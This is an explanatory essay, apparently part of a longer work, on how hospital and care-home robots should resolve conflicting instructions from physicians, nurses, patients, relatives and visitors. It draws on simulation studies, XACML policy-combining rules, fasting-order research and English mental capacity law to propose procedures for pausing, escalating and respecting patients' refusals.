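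Telling a team that everyone is equal may achieve less. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) describes a simulation in which a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused one on religious grounds. Most of the trainees complied, and most didn't question the order even in teams the researchers had set up without a hierarchy.

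Whole teams can also fail to object. Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017), in *Errors During Resuscitation*, gave 48 children's resuscitation teams a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician entered and gave an incorrect drug order. According to Simply Psychology, half of the teams followed it, and they were more likely to do so when the actor behaved more hierarchically. Each team had several people who could have spoken up, so adding more people to the room is not enough. When a robot receives an order and nobody objects, somebody may still think the order is wrong.

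### Rank without the duty to question

A robot that takes orders directly from physicians bypasses the nurse, whose job is to question those orders. Moxi's maker hopes to let discharge orders trigger the robot's errands, which may be harmless when the errand is to fetch a bag for a patient's belongings. Drugs are a different case. Hofling's nurses had the bottle in their hands and could still have refused to give the dose. If a prescription sent a robot to the bedside and the robot opened its drawer for the patient, the nurse might learn of the dose only after the patient had swallowed it.

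Keeping a nurse in the process doesn't solve the problem if the robot ranks physicians above nurses. Suppose a physician sends the robot to bed 9 with 50 mg of a drug, and the nurse tells it to wait because yesterday's dose was 5 mg. A robot that follows the higher rank will ignore the nurse and continue. Its ranking reflects the physician's authority to decide on treatment but omits the nurse's duty to question the decision, the physician's duty to answer, and the charge nurse's duty to take up the matter if the answer is unsatisfactory.

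The role-based model in the previous section has no place for these duties, because a permission says what a person may do and not what that person must do. A designer could represent the effect of the nurse's duty by adding a condition to the delivery:

**A prescriber has ordered the drug, AND no nurse caring for the patient has an unanswered objection to it.**

The physician still outranks the nurse in deciding what the patient should have, since the nurse's objection can't change a 50 mg order to 5 mg. But the objection does hold up the delivery, and how much power that gives the nurse depends on what counts as an answer. If the physician can clear the objection by repeating the command, the second condition has no effect. If only the nurse can clear it, she has a veto over treatment, which she doesn't have on the ward. The clinical chain suggests a middle course, in which the physician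 has to respond to the objection itself, for example by confirming that 50 mg is intended and explaining why, and the robot alerts the charge nurse if the nurse still disagrees.

A hold like this can do harm if the nurse is mistaken, since a patient with a serious infection may need the antibiotic within the hour. Holds can also be overused, and physicians who receive ten trivial objections a day will start to clear them without reading them. The robot's designers also need general rules for settling conflicts, because not all disagreements on a ward are between a physician and a nurse.

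### A robot that stops the line

Some nurses would like a robot to raise objections for them. For *Coordinating Clinical Teams* (2019), Taylor, Lee and colleagues spent three months on a collaborative design process with nurses from five American hospitals, whose fields included critical care, paediatrics and anaesthesia. They interviewed the nurses about teamwork and how a robot that can detect and follow groups of people might support it.

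The nurses imagined a robotic crash cart, the trolley that holds drugs and equipment for resuscitation. It would drive itself to the patient, guide the team through the procedure and open the right drawers. They also wanted to use the robot to "stop the line", a phrase from factories where any worker who sees a fault can halt production. The robot would object when a physician skipped a safety protocol or checklist. If someone contaminated a sterile area by touching it, the robot would tell the physician so that the nurse didn't have to.

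Having a robot give reminders is attractive because it has no career to damage. A physician may also be less offended by a machine that gives everyone the same reminder than by a nurse who appears to challenge the physician's competence. Taylor and colleagues report that the nurses in their study saw the robot as a neutral third party. They add that checklists were supposed to give nurses this kind of support, but that the power imbalance between nurses and physicians keeps teams from using them properly.

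A robot's neutrality would depend on who set its rules. If the head of surgery can switch off the sterile-field warning, the robot supports nurses only as long as the head of surgery agrees. The same cameras could also be used to report nurses' mistakes to their managers. And if nurses come to expect the robot to speak, they may stay silent when it misses something, as each person did in the Stanford incident. The study shows what nurses want from such a robot, but it didn't test whether physicians would listen to one.

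The crash carts that Taylor's group has built since then have more modest functions. *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025) describes three versions, all controlled remotely by people. The first delivers supplies, the second also recommends them by opening drawers, and the third uses lights, speech and alerts to recommend supplies and remind the team of tasks. The researchers took the second version to a medical training event. *RFM-HRI* (2026) uses a semi-autonomous cart that guides people to items, and examines how they react when it fails. Such failures also matter for stopping the line, because a team that has seen a cart point to the wrong drawer has reason to ignore its next warning.

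A small experiment in Japan tested whether a robot could weaken a medical hierarchy in conversation. Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024), in *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, put 30 participants into groups of three, each with one experienced doctor and two students or junior doctors. The groups discussed questions about AI in medicine around a robot 28 cm tall. In one condition, the robot ignored the senior doctor, turned towards the juniors when they spoke, and every minute asked the quieter one, "What do you think?" In another it treated all three alike, and in a third it stayed still. Despite the paper's title, Komura and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions. The groups were also discussing policy at a table, where interrupting a senior doctor is much less risky than during a resuscitation.

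### Do nurses and physicians question a robot?

Staff have to be willing to reject a robot's advice when it is wrong. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 24 nurses and physicians on a simulated labour ward. Each participant played the resource nurse, who assigns nurses to patients and patients to rooms. They each played four ten-minute sessions, each representing four hours on the ward.

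A small humanoid robot gave spoken advice in two of the sessions, and a computer gave it in the other two, using the same synthetic voice. Each gave good advice in one session and bad advice in the other, and participants didn't know which they were getting. The software had learned from more than 3,000 decisions by seven experienced resource nurses in the same simulation. To produce bad advice, the researchers reversed its preferences, so that it might recommend putting a new patient in an occupied room.

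| Adviser | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

The differences between the robot and the computer were not statistically significant. This is reassuring, because earlier experiments, mostly with people who weren't experts in the task, had suggested that a robot's physical presence makes people trust it too much. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that experts may be less susceptible. Still, participants accepted about one in eight of the robot's bad suggestions. They responded to advice in a little over two seconds on average, which left little time to question it.

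The order of the sessions may have mattered. Participants accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad advice when the advice in the previous session had been good, compared with 6.7% when it had also been bad. The robot's rates were 16.0% and 9.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gombolay and colleagues see this as an advantage of the robot, but the two rates after good advice are nearly the same, and each is based on only about 50 suggestions. A good record may make people less careful with either kind of adviser, which would be more worrying.

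When the advice came from the robot, its quality also made less difference to how deceptive or suspicious participants rated the adviser. The researchers welcome this as tolerance of errors, but it could be a weakness on a ward, where a nurse should become more suspicious of a robot that keeps recommending occupied rooms.

The experiment shows that clinicians can reject a robot's advice about staffing and rooms, but not that they would reject an unsafe treatment from a robot passing on a physician's order. In the simulation, the robot had no rank and participants had a button for rejecting its advice. When a robot brings a drug and says "Dr Smith has ordered 20 mg", its message carries the physician's authority, and the nurse's position is closer to that in Hofling's experiment. It would be safer for the robot to show the dose, the usual maximum and the prescriber's name, and to give the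 nurse a way to object.

Gombolay and colleagues also ran a pilot on a real labour ward. The robot read the ward's status board with its camera, suggested assignments and listened to the resource nurse's spoken reply, but the nurse made the final decision.

### One commander in an emergency

During a resuscitation there may be no time to go up the chain of command. The team has to coordinate chest compressions, shocks and drugs, and contradictory instructions can delay all of them. Nurses in South Africa described this problem in *Challenges for Optimum Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in the Emergency Departments of Limpopo Province*. One said that doctors gave different orders and even argued in front of patients, each citing their own training. The nurse wanted a standard method to follow.

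The case for a single commander is stronger when the team includes a robot. Experienced staff who hear two instructions can often tell which one to follow from a glance or a tone of voice. If one doctor asks a robotic crash cart for adrenaline and another asks for the defibrillator, the cart may open the wrong drawer or keep switching between the two requests. If the team has named a leader, the cart can follow that person's instructions.

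The evidence that good leadership helps is clearer than the evidence that designating a leader does. *Importance of leadership in cardiac arrest situations* reports a study in which teams cooperated and resuscitated better when the leader gave them more structure. This is a correlation, and capable teams may also be easier to organise. Haude and Marsch (2020), in *The impact of brief written leadership instructions on leadership behaviour*, note that earlier trials found no benefit from designating a leader, possibly because the people chosen didn't know how to lead.

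The leader can also be wrong. Another Limpopo nurse described moving a deteriorating patient to the resuscitation room, but the team leader sent the patient back. In the experiment by Delaloye and colleagues, the incorrect order came from a senior physician who arrived partway through. A cart that automatically obeyed the most senior person present would have started following that physician at that point. It would be better for the cart to keep following the existing leader until that person hands over leadership aloud.

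The cart can take commands only from the team leader while anyone on the team may still challenge a dose. If a nurse says, "I'm concerned, that's ten times the usual amount," the leader can check the figure while the others continue compressions.

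## What should a robot do when two authorised people disagree?

A ward usually has no team leader giving instructions for everyone, so a robot needs a rule for conflicts. For example, a patient is due to have an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down her throat, at 15.00. The evening before, a physician entered an order for her to have nothing by mouth from midnight. At 12.00 her nurse tells the robot to bring water so she can take her tablets. At 12.05 the patient asks for water because she is thirsty, and at 12.10 her visiting sister asks for some too.

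The physician's instruction is a clinical order and the others are commands, but the robot can treat the order in the patient's record as a ban on bringing her drinks. The nurse is allowed to have the robot bring water to her patients, and the patient is allowed to have it bring water to her own bed. The sister has neither permission.

### Seven rules for one glass of water

Several of the possible rules have names in XACML, a computer language for writing access policies. In OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Core Spec*, each policy that applies to a request may return "Permit" or "Deny", and a combining algorithm turns the results into one. OASIS wrote these algorithms to combine policies, so using them to settle disputes between people is an adaptation.

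Under "deny-overrides", a single Deny overrides any number of Permits, and "permit-overrides" does the reverse. "First-applicable" uses the result of the first rule in a list that applies. "Only-one-applicable" returns a policy's result if it is the only one that applies, and "Indeterminate" if more than one does. This is the closest XACML comes to stopping and escalating, although the robot's designer would still have to decide whom to ask. None of the standard algorithms is based on rank or time of arrival, but users can define their own.

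| Rule | How the robot decides | Endoscopy going ahead | Endoscopy cancelled, order still in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of role | Follows the most senior role: physician, then nurse, then patient | No water | No water |
| First come, first served | Follows the earliest instruction, the physician's | No water | No water |
| Latest command wins | Follows the last person with permission, the patient | Water | Water |
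| Any prohibition wins (deny-overrides) | Finds one Deny, the fasting order | No water | No water |
| Any permission wins (permit-overrides) | Finds one Permit, the nurse's | Water | Water |
| First matching rule (first-applicable) | Takes the first rule on its list that applies | No water if the fasting rule is listed first | No water if the fasting rule is listed first |
| Stop and escalate | Finds a conflict and asks a person | Waits for an answer | Waits, then water if that person knows of the cancellation |

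The latest command is sometimes the best one. In a fictional care-home scenario by Stegner and colleagues, a caregiver programs a robot to empty residents' bins at bedtime. Another caregiver, who is helping a resident sort her post, tells it to leave the bin until later because they are still using it. The second caregiver is in the room and knows something that the first did not. But the patient who asks for water at 12.05 may know nothing new about her endoscopy, so the time of her request is a poor reason to prefer it. If the robot always follows the latest command, two people who disagree can also keep reversing it by repeating themselves, and the more persistent one gets their way.

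If the robot follows the first rule that matches, the order of the list settles the dispute. Someone chose that order, perhaps months earlier and without this patient in mind, and moving one rule up or down would change whether she gets a drink.

The rules also differ when the robot can't read the patient's record. If the fasting policy produces an error but the nurse's permission is valid, deny-overrides returns Indeterminate, because the policy might have returned Deny. "Permit-unless-deny" would send the water, since it allows anything that no policy has denied. "Deny-unless-permit" would also send it, even if the robot could read the fasting order, because one Permit is enough. A hospital that chose between these two by name could easily pick "deny-unless-permit" for sounding stricter and get the opposite of what it wanted.

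### When the procedure is cancelled

Suppose the endoscopy unit cancelled the procedure at 11.00 and nobody updated the order. A robot that obeys the higher-ranking person, the first command or any prohibition would leave the patient thirsty for no reason. So would a robot that applies the first matching rule, if the fasting rule comes first. A robot that obeys the latest command or any permission would give her water, but only by luck, because it would also do so if the endoscopy were going ahead. None of these six rules depends on whether the procedure is still planned.

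Physicians often order a fast for a procedure that never takes place. *Characteristics and Outcomes of Fasting Orders Among Medical Inpatients* (Sorita, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 924 fasting orders at an American academic hospital. In 183 cases (19.8%) the procedure did not happen. The plan had changed in 75 of these, the patient had improved in 29, and the patient had eaten in only one. The study did not measure how long the orders stayed in force after a cancellation, so it can't show how many patients went thirsty because an order was left in place.

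Fasting still matters because a patient under anaesthesia can inhale the contents of her stomach, which is rare but can kill her. If the robot's only information is that a fasting order exists, following the order is a reasonable way to avoid the worse mistake of feeding a patient who needs to fast. But the burden of unnecessary fasting adds up. In an earlier study at the same hospital, *Frequency and Appropriateness of Fasting Orders in the Hospital* (2015), the typical order lasted 12.8 hours, and reviewers judged 23.3% of the orders they examined to be avoidable.

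Linking the prohibition to its reason would be a better remedy than a new combining rule. If the fasting order depended on the endoscopy booking, cancelling the booking could end the fast or at least prompt someone to review it. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hypothetical hospital robot that ranks moral principles instead of people. Such a robot would put preventing harm under anaesthesia before relieving thirst, but that harm would no longer be a reason to withhold the drink once there was no anaesthetic to prepare for. The robot would still have to learn of the cancellation.

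The robot could also tell people why it is refusing. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses a command, partly to help the user judge whether to override it. A nurse who is told only that the robot can't bring water has nothing to check, but if the robot mentions a fasting order for an endoscopy at three, she can reply that the endoscopy has been cancelled. The robot would have to be more discreet with the sister, who may not be entitled to know about the procedure.

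Their position paper also proposes that a user may override a refusal when the danger is to herself, but not when it is to other people. Applied literally to the ward, this rule would let the patient override the fasting order, since the patient would bear the risk, but would not let the nurse do so. That reverses the usual hierarchy, and whether a patient may go against medical advice also depends on consent and capacity.

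### Does the nurse really disagree with the physician?

The physician wants the patient's stomach empty enough for the procedure, and the nurse wants the patient to take some tablets with a mouthful of water. In many hospitals these instructions are compatible. According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Sip Til Send* (2026), patients may take their regular medicines while fasting unless there is a clinical reason to withhold them. Most adults may also sip up to 200 mL of water an hour until staff call them to theatre, though an individual fasting plan takes precedence.

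People make the same mistake as a robot that lets any prohibition override an instruction. Bhadresha, Hossain and colleagues (2022) found that 25 of 41 patients at an English hospital had missed doses of their medicines before surgery. For 19 of them, the recorded reason was that they were nil by mouth, although the guidelines said that most medicines should continue. The team held meetings with nurses and put posters on the drug trolleys that listed which medicines to give and which to withhold. A month later, 16 of 41 patients in a new group missed doses.

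The posters replaced one broad prohibition with more specific instructions, and a robot's designer could do the same. The policy could allow a small cup of water with prescribed tablets but refuse a jug. XACML can attach obligations, which are actions that must accompany a decision, so a Permit could include a limit on the amount. The patient's request at 12.05 would then be treated separately from the nurse's, because the patient wants water to quench her thirst.

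Nurses' beliefs also affect which conflicts reach the robot. *Registered nurses’ knowledge and practice of preoperative fasting and medication administration* (King, de Goede and Bell, 2024) surveyed 68 nurses at a South African hospital. Only 33 said they would give regular medicines during a fast, and 19 would allow sips of water up to the time of surgery. The other nurses might never send the robot for water, so it would have no disagreement to detect.

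### Asking someone to decide

Stopping and escalating is the only rule in the table that lets the robot find out about the cancellation, and only if it asks the right person. The physician who wrote the order may have gone home, but the endoscopy unit can tell the robot whether the procedure is still on, and a physician on duty can lift the order.

The robot also needs something to do while it waits. *Nurses’ Recognition and Care of Thirst in Perioperative Patients in Japan* reports that, of 200 ward nurses who had cared for thirsty patients after surgery, 189 had offered them water to rinse their mouths and 39 had asked a doctor whether the patient could drink. A robot might likewise message the nurse about a mouth rinse, which could bring some relief before the dispute is settled. It will also need a fallback rule in case nobody answers. When a procedure may be imminent, refusing the drink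 is sensible, provided the robot keeps trying to reach someone and doesn't treat silence as agreement.

### What caregivers wanted

In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) asked care workers how a robot should handle instructions from several people. They studied seven caregivers at one facility in the American Midwest that offered both independent and assisted living. Each caregiver was observed at work, interviewed, or both. The five who were interviewed sketched a robot that might help them and responded to pictures of existing ones.

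All but one of the caregivers, presumably four of the five interviewed, wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One wanted a nurse manager at the top to program the robot's priorities, but also wanted the robot to respond to caregivers as needs arose during a shift. This combines rank with the latest-command rule. Another doubted that the robot should do everything people asked, and recalled a resident who had said she wanted somebody to kill her.

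The caregivers also wanted people to supervise tasks in which a failure could harm residents. One thought a staff member should double-check meals against each resident's diet, such as low-salt food or thickened drinks. Another said a caregiver would stop a malfunctioning robot and show it how to do the task correctly.

Stegner and Mutlu suggest that a "super user" could set the robot's routine while other caregivers adjust it during the day. If a resident asked for something outside the prescribed care, such as a diabetic resident asking for sweets, the robot would check with a caregiver. One of their guidelines goes further and has the robot clear residents' requests with caregivers before carrying them out. In the assisted living section, residents were already waiting while caregivers interrupted one task for another, so a robot that asked about every glass of water would add to the interruptions.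 It would also give staff a say in small choices that residents can make for themselves.

The study offers some support for a hierarchy with human checks, but it relies on the opinions of a few people who had never worked with a robot. It didn't include residents, relatives or administrators, so it can't show whether they would accept the same hierarchy.

### Administrators who are absent and visitors who are present

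Administrators may have more influence than anyone at the bedside over whether a patient gets a glass of water, because they can choose the rule for combining conflicting instructions and the default settings in the ordering system. Suppose the system automatically offers "nothing by mouth after midnight" and the physician accepts it. The robot receives this as a physician's order, although an administrator chose the hour. If the robot ranks people by role, it gives the default as much weight as a medical decision.

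*American Society of Anesthesiologists Guidance on Periprocedural Fasting* (Sparling, Edmiston and colleagues, October 2026) recommends that hospitals eliminate such midnight orders, including those that the system fills in automatically. The guidance is mainly about patients on feeding tubes, but this recommendation is for hospitals as a whole. Midnight was the starting point for 662 of the 924 orders at the hospital that Sorita and colleagues studied.

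A policy that works for most patients will sometimes be wrong for one of them, often when its author is off duty. Each policy on a robot should therefore name someone on duty who can suspend it for a single patient. If a patient's endoscopy is cancelled, for example, the nurse shouldn't have to convince the committee that wrote the endoscopy policy before the robot stops applying it to that patient. Administrators could use a record of suspensions to see which policies need changing.

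Visitors have the opposite problem, since they are at the bedside but have little authority. The patient's sister can't cancel a fasting order, but suppose she says, "The doctor told us an hour ago that it's cancelled." She may be the only person near the robot who knows this. The robot shouldn't bring the water on her word alone, but it should report what she said to someone who can confirm it. If it ignored people who lack permission to change the order, it would lose the most useful information in the example.

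Under Martha's Rule, relatives of patients in English hospitals can request an urgent review from a separate critical care team. BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* reports that the scheme followed the death of Martha Mills from sepsis after staff did not listen to her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived with earlier intensive care.

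NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes a scheme in which a visitor can make clinicians look at a patient but cannot choose the treatment. It does not involve robots, but the same division of authority would suit them. Hospitals received 16,160 calls under the scheme from September 2024 to May 2026, 72% of them through the route for families and carers. Of the 4,986 calls about acute deterioration, 2,965 led to changes in treatment. Those figures include calls from patients and staff, so they don't show how often relatives were right.

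### Should anyone be able to stop the robot?

Under the permission table for a ward robot, anyone could stop it from moving, but starting most tasks required a particular role. This is a version of "any prohibition wins" that lets even visitors prohibit an action. It suits a delivery robot because people can prevent a collision without logging in, and a mistaken stop does little harm.

The rule becomes more dangerous when the robot is already supporting a person. For example, a robotic lift may be moving a patient from bed to chair in a sling when a visitor thinks the patient looks frightened and presses the stop button. The patient is left hanging in the air, which makes her situation worse if she is in pain or having trouble breathing. An exoskeleton that stops while someone is walking in it poses a similar problem.

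A robot needs a safe stopping state, a position it can hold without further instructions or power until help arrives, and without putting anyone in more danger. For a delivery robot, this might mean standing still with its drawer locked, clear of doors and beds. For a lift, it means a bed or chair is supporting the patient's weight. A robot arm holding up a patient's leg may have to keep holding it until someone can take over.

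When the visitor presses "stop", it makes sense for the lift to halt at once, keep supporting the patient and summon help. If "stop" instead meant "go to the nearest safe stopping state", the lift would automatically lower the patient. That would crush her hand if it were trapped beneath the sling, which may be why the visitor pressed the button. But if she were slipping out, holding her in the air would be the greater danger. The robot can't distinguish these cases from the command alone, so a trained member of staff should decide whether to lower her, raise her or release her by hand. That person should already be in the room before the lift starts, and there should be a way to lower the patient if the power fails.

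Visitors can also use the rule to block care. A son who distrusts robots might stop one every time it approaches his mother with an antibiotic. The robot can't safely ignore his third "stop", because this time he may have seen a real danger. But the nurse can take the antibiotic from the drawer and carry it to the bed herself, so he can't block his mother's treatment by stopping the robot. If the mother tells the robot to stop, she may be refusing the medicine, and the nurse has to find out before giving it.

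If many people can stop a robot and only one can restart it, it will spend much of its time stopped. A resident with dementia might repeatedly halt a delivery robot while the only nurse who can release it is helping someone shower. Any member of the care staff who can see that the way is clear could restart a robot carrying linen. If a visitor stops a robotic patient lift, only someone trained to use it should restart it, after checking on the patient and finding out why the visitor pressed the button.

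## When does a patient's refusal bind the robot?

A patient can refuse an antibiotic, while her son can only delay it by repeatedly stopping the robot. If she can make that decision, no nurse, physician or administrator can authorise the robot to give her the drug, apart from exceptions such as compulsory treatment under mental health law. If she can't, her refusal still counts, but someone else has to decide what to do. Lawmakers wrote these rules for human staff, so applying them to robots is an inference.

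### The right to make an unwise decision

Treatment normally requires consent, and a patient with decision-making capacity may refuse it for a bad reason or for no reason. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) includes an example by the philosopher Fabio Fossa. A robot feeds a very weak patient without ever hurting her, and it continues after she decides, with her judgement intact, to stop eating. Feeding her after she has refused wrongs her, even though an engineer could call the robot safe.

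In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test. Staff must presume that a patient has capacity unless they establish otherwise, and they must first take all practicable steps to help her decide. An unwise decision does not by itself show that she lacks capacity, and nor does her age, appearance or diagnosis. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of four things:

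- understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each choice and of not choosing;
- retain that information, if only for a short time;
- use or weigh it in reaching a decision;
- communicate the decision by any means.

The official commentary on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* calls this a "functional" test because it assesses how the person decides. It applies to one decision at one time. A patient may be able to refuse a sleeping tablet but unable to weigh up an operation, and by evening may be unable to decide about the tablet either.

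American clinicians usually look for four similar abilities, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988: to understand the information, appreciate how it applies to oneself, reason about the options, and express a choice. The main difference from the English wording is appreciation. A patient who can explain gangrene but insists her own black toes are merely dirty understands the information without appreciating it. An English assessor would probably reach the same conclusion by asking whether she can use or weigh what she has heard.

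### When the patient can't decide

If a patient lacks capacity, the English Act requires whoever decides for her to act in her best interests. The decision-maker must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and whether she is likely to regain capacity, and should consult her carers and family where practicable. Her refusal is therefore part of the evidence about her interests, though it no longer settles the matter. The decision-maker must also consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the same purpose.

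A patient may have refused a particular treatment in advance, while she had capacity. If that advance decision is valid and covers the situation, it binds staff as her present refusal would. She may also have given someone a lasting power of attorney, which lets that person consent to treatment or refuse it for her. The attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it.

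A daughter who holds power of attorney for her mother's treatment can make a decision only if her mother lacks the capacity to make it, or the daughter reasonably believes that she does. A robot can't determine this from a role labelled "attorney" in its permission system. It should pass the daughter's instruction to staff, who can check the power of attorney and her mother's condition.

The Act also lets staff restrain a patient only if they reasonably believe that she lacks capacity and that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her. The restraint must be in proportion to how likely and how serious that harm is. Staff restrain a patient if they use or threaten force to do something she resists, or if they restrict her movement, whether or not she resists. A care worker who keeps a lifting robot running while a resident pushes it away is using force on her, and wanting to get everyone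 up before breakfast would not justify it.

Hiding medicine in food avoids a struggle, but it also prevents the patient from refusing. Staff may not do this to a patient who has capacity. If the patient lacks capacity, staff need a best-interests decision for the particular medicine, and normally a pharmacist's advice, because crushing a tablet can change how it works. A robot told to "bring the yoghurt" might have no record that the yoghurt contains a sedative. If the patient asks what is in it, the robot should fetch a member of staff instead of saying that it is only yoghurt.

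A resident's objections can matter in court too. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, its 2014 decision on when care amounts to a deprivation of liberty (Souresh and Cairns, 2026, *A new era for detention in care*). Health workers had relied on that decision's "acid test" to judge when legal safeguards applied, and its loss alarmed disability charities, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*.

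Objections have featured prominently in cases since then. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026) describes one. The same project's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) reports another, in which the judge noted that a woman was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". A care home robot that logged each push as an obstacle in its path would discard this kind of evidence.

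### Pause, report, assess, resume

These rules suggest a procedure for a robot that staff have told to do something the patient refuses:

1. **Pause.** The robot stops in a safe state. It does this for any apparent refusal, including a push or a turned head, whether or not the patient has capacity.
2. **Report.** It tells the member of staff responsible what the patient said or did, without guessing at the reason.
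3. **Assess.** Someone with the authority to do so goes to the patient, finds out what she is refusing, and assesses her capacity if there is reason to doubt it.
4. **Resume only on a recorded decision.** The record names the person who decided, the action, the grounds and the time at which the decision expires.

The nurse who sent the robot can't restart it just by repeating the command. As with the fasting order, the robot should say why it has stopped. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), which considers a care-home robot that fetches things, recommends that the robot also suggest another solution if it can.

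Suppose Ruth, who has capacity, declines a blood-thinning tablet because she hates the bruises it causes. The robot keeps the tablet locked away and messages her nurse. The nurse explains the risk of a stroke without it, and Ruth still says no. The nurse may think this foolish, but she records the refusal, tells the prescriber, and sends the robot away with the tablet. The prescriber can offer Ruth something else, but nobody should keep sending the robot back until she gives in.

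Daniel has delirium, a sudden confusion that often comes with illness and can change from hour to hour. In the morning he understands why he needs an antibiotic and agrees to it. At ten at night he refuses it because he thinks the nurse is poisoning him. Staff should wait until he is lucid if the dose can safely be delayed. Otherwise, a clinician has to assess him and decide what is in his best interests.

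The record needs an expiry time so that a decision recorded at ten that night does not authorise the robot to ignore Daniel at eight the next morning. If the robot reacts only to refusals, the procedure will also fail if Daniel says yes while he is too confused to consent. Staff therefore need to tell the robot when a patient's agreement also requires a check.

Maria has advanced dementia and pushes a lifting robot away. She can't explain why, but the push is enough to make the robot stop. A care worker might find that the sling is pinching her, that she needs the toilet, or that the machine frightens her. She may be refusing the robot rather than the move to her chair. If she is calm when two people move her with an ordinary hoist, that method is less restrictive, and there is little case for using the robot against her resistance. Using the hoist will be inconvenient for a home that bought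 the robot so that one person could do the work of two.

Patients with capacity may also object to the robot but not the treatment, or to the treatment but not the robot. Ruth might refuse a tablet from a robot but take it from a nurse, or welcome the robot's company but refuse the tablet. If the robot records "medication refused" in the first case, her physician may change a prescription she never objected to.

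A patient can keep some choices even when the law permits treatment against her will. For *The psychiatric mental health nurse's ethical considerations* (2023), Manderius, Clintståhl and colleagues interviewed 12 Swedish psychiatric nurses about legally authorised coercion. The nurses described letting patients choose which side an injection went in, who gave it and who stayed with them afterwards. Likewise, a recorded decision to treat Maria against her will should still let her refuse the robot if a person can do the job.

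### Why the robot shouldn't assess capacity alone

A robot could ask the four questions in the English test at any hour, in the same words for everyone. But an assessor also has to help the patient answer, which may mean finding her hearing aid, drawing a picture, or coming back when her pain has eased. If the robot's speech recognition can't handle a stroke patient's slurred speech, it may wrongly record her as unable to communicate.

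The right assessor also depends on the decision. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, explains that friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward daily matters, while a health professional may need to assess it for medical treatment. The Act protects a person who takes reasonable steps to establish whether the patient lacks capacity and reasonably believes that the patient lacks it. A nurse who has only read "capacity: no" on a robot's screen is unlikely to have taken those steps.

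Delivering a tablet also conflicts with judging whether a refusal to take it is valid, so the same robot should not do both. The robot could still help the assessor by recording when Daniel was lucid or repeating an explanation as often as he wanted.

### The Andersons' medication robot

The best-known attempt to program a robot's response to refusal is by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. Their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* describes Nao, a small humanoid robot that could bring a patient medicine, remind the patient to take it, and email an overseer if the patient did not. The robot never forces anyone to take the medicine. The Andersons gave it an ethical rule that determines when to remind the patient, when to accept a refusal, and when to report it.

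The overseer, typically a physician, first enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit of taking it and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each possible action would satisfy or violate its duties to prevent harm, benefit the patient and respect the patient's autonomy. These scores change over time, so the robot may accept a refusal at noon but report it at four.

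Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the scales for a later version. Preventing harm and respecting autonomy each run from −1 to +1, and benefit runs from −2 to +2. Positive scores mean that the action satisfies the duty, and negative scores mean that it violates it. The robot subtracts the scores for not notifying the overseer from the scores for notifying. If Δ stands for this difference, notifying is preferable when any one of these conditions holds:

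- **Δharm ≥ 1**
- **Δbenefit ≥ 3**
- **Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1**

Scores in the table are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. The last row is one of the Andersons' examples, with a benefit score of zero added. The other two rows apply their scales to hypothetical medicines.

| If the patient misses the dose | Notify | Don't notify | Difference | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
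| Loses a small benefit | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Accept the refusal |
| Loses a large benefit | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notify |
| Comes to harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |

The third condition covers cases in which notifying reduces autonomy little or not at all. It never applies in the three rows, because notifying reduces autonomy by two points in each. Read literally, the condition also favours notifying when the two actions score the same, which may be unintended.

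A program derived the rule from cases on which ethicists agreed. It started with a rule that matched every case and narrowed it until it gave the agreed answer in each training case. An early version decided whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind. That problem had only 18 possible cases, and a rule learned from four of them gave the accepted answer in the other 14.

That early rule allowed a challenge only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous. The rule in *Robot Be Good* has no such condition, and it assumes that the patient is a competent adult. The robot therefore reports some refusals that the patient is entitled to make. These reports are compatible with the right to refuse as long as they lead to a conversation rather than force.

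Anderson and Anderson illustrate the rule with an imagined care home robot. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this because only his comfort is at stake. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. The resident ignores the robot, so it explains the problem. When he still doesn't answer, it tells a nurse.

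Refusals are sometimes ambiguous. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a resident who postpones a medicine reminder once, then acknowledges it but doesn't take the medicine. The resident may have forgotten, or may be avoiding an argument. One option is for the robot to remind the resident again and leave the choice to them.

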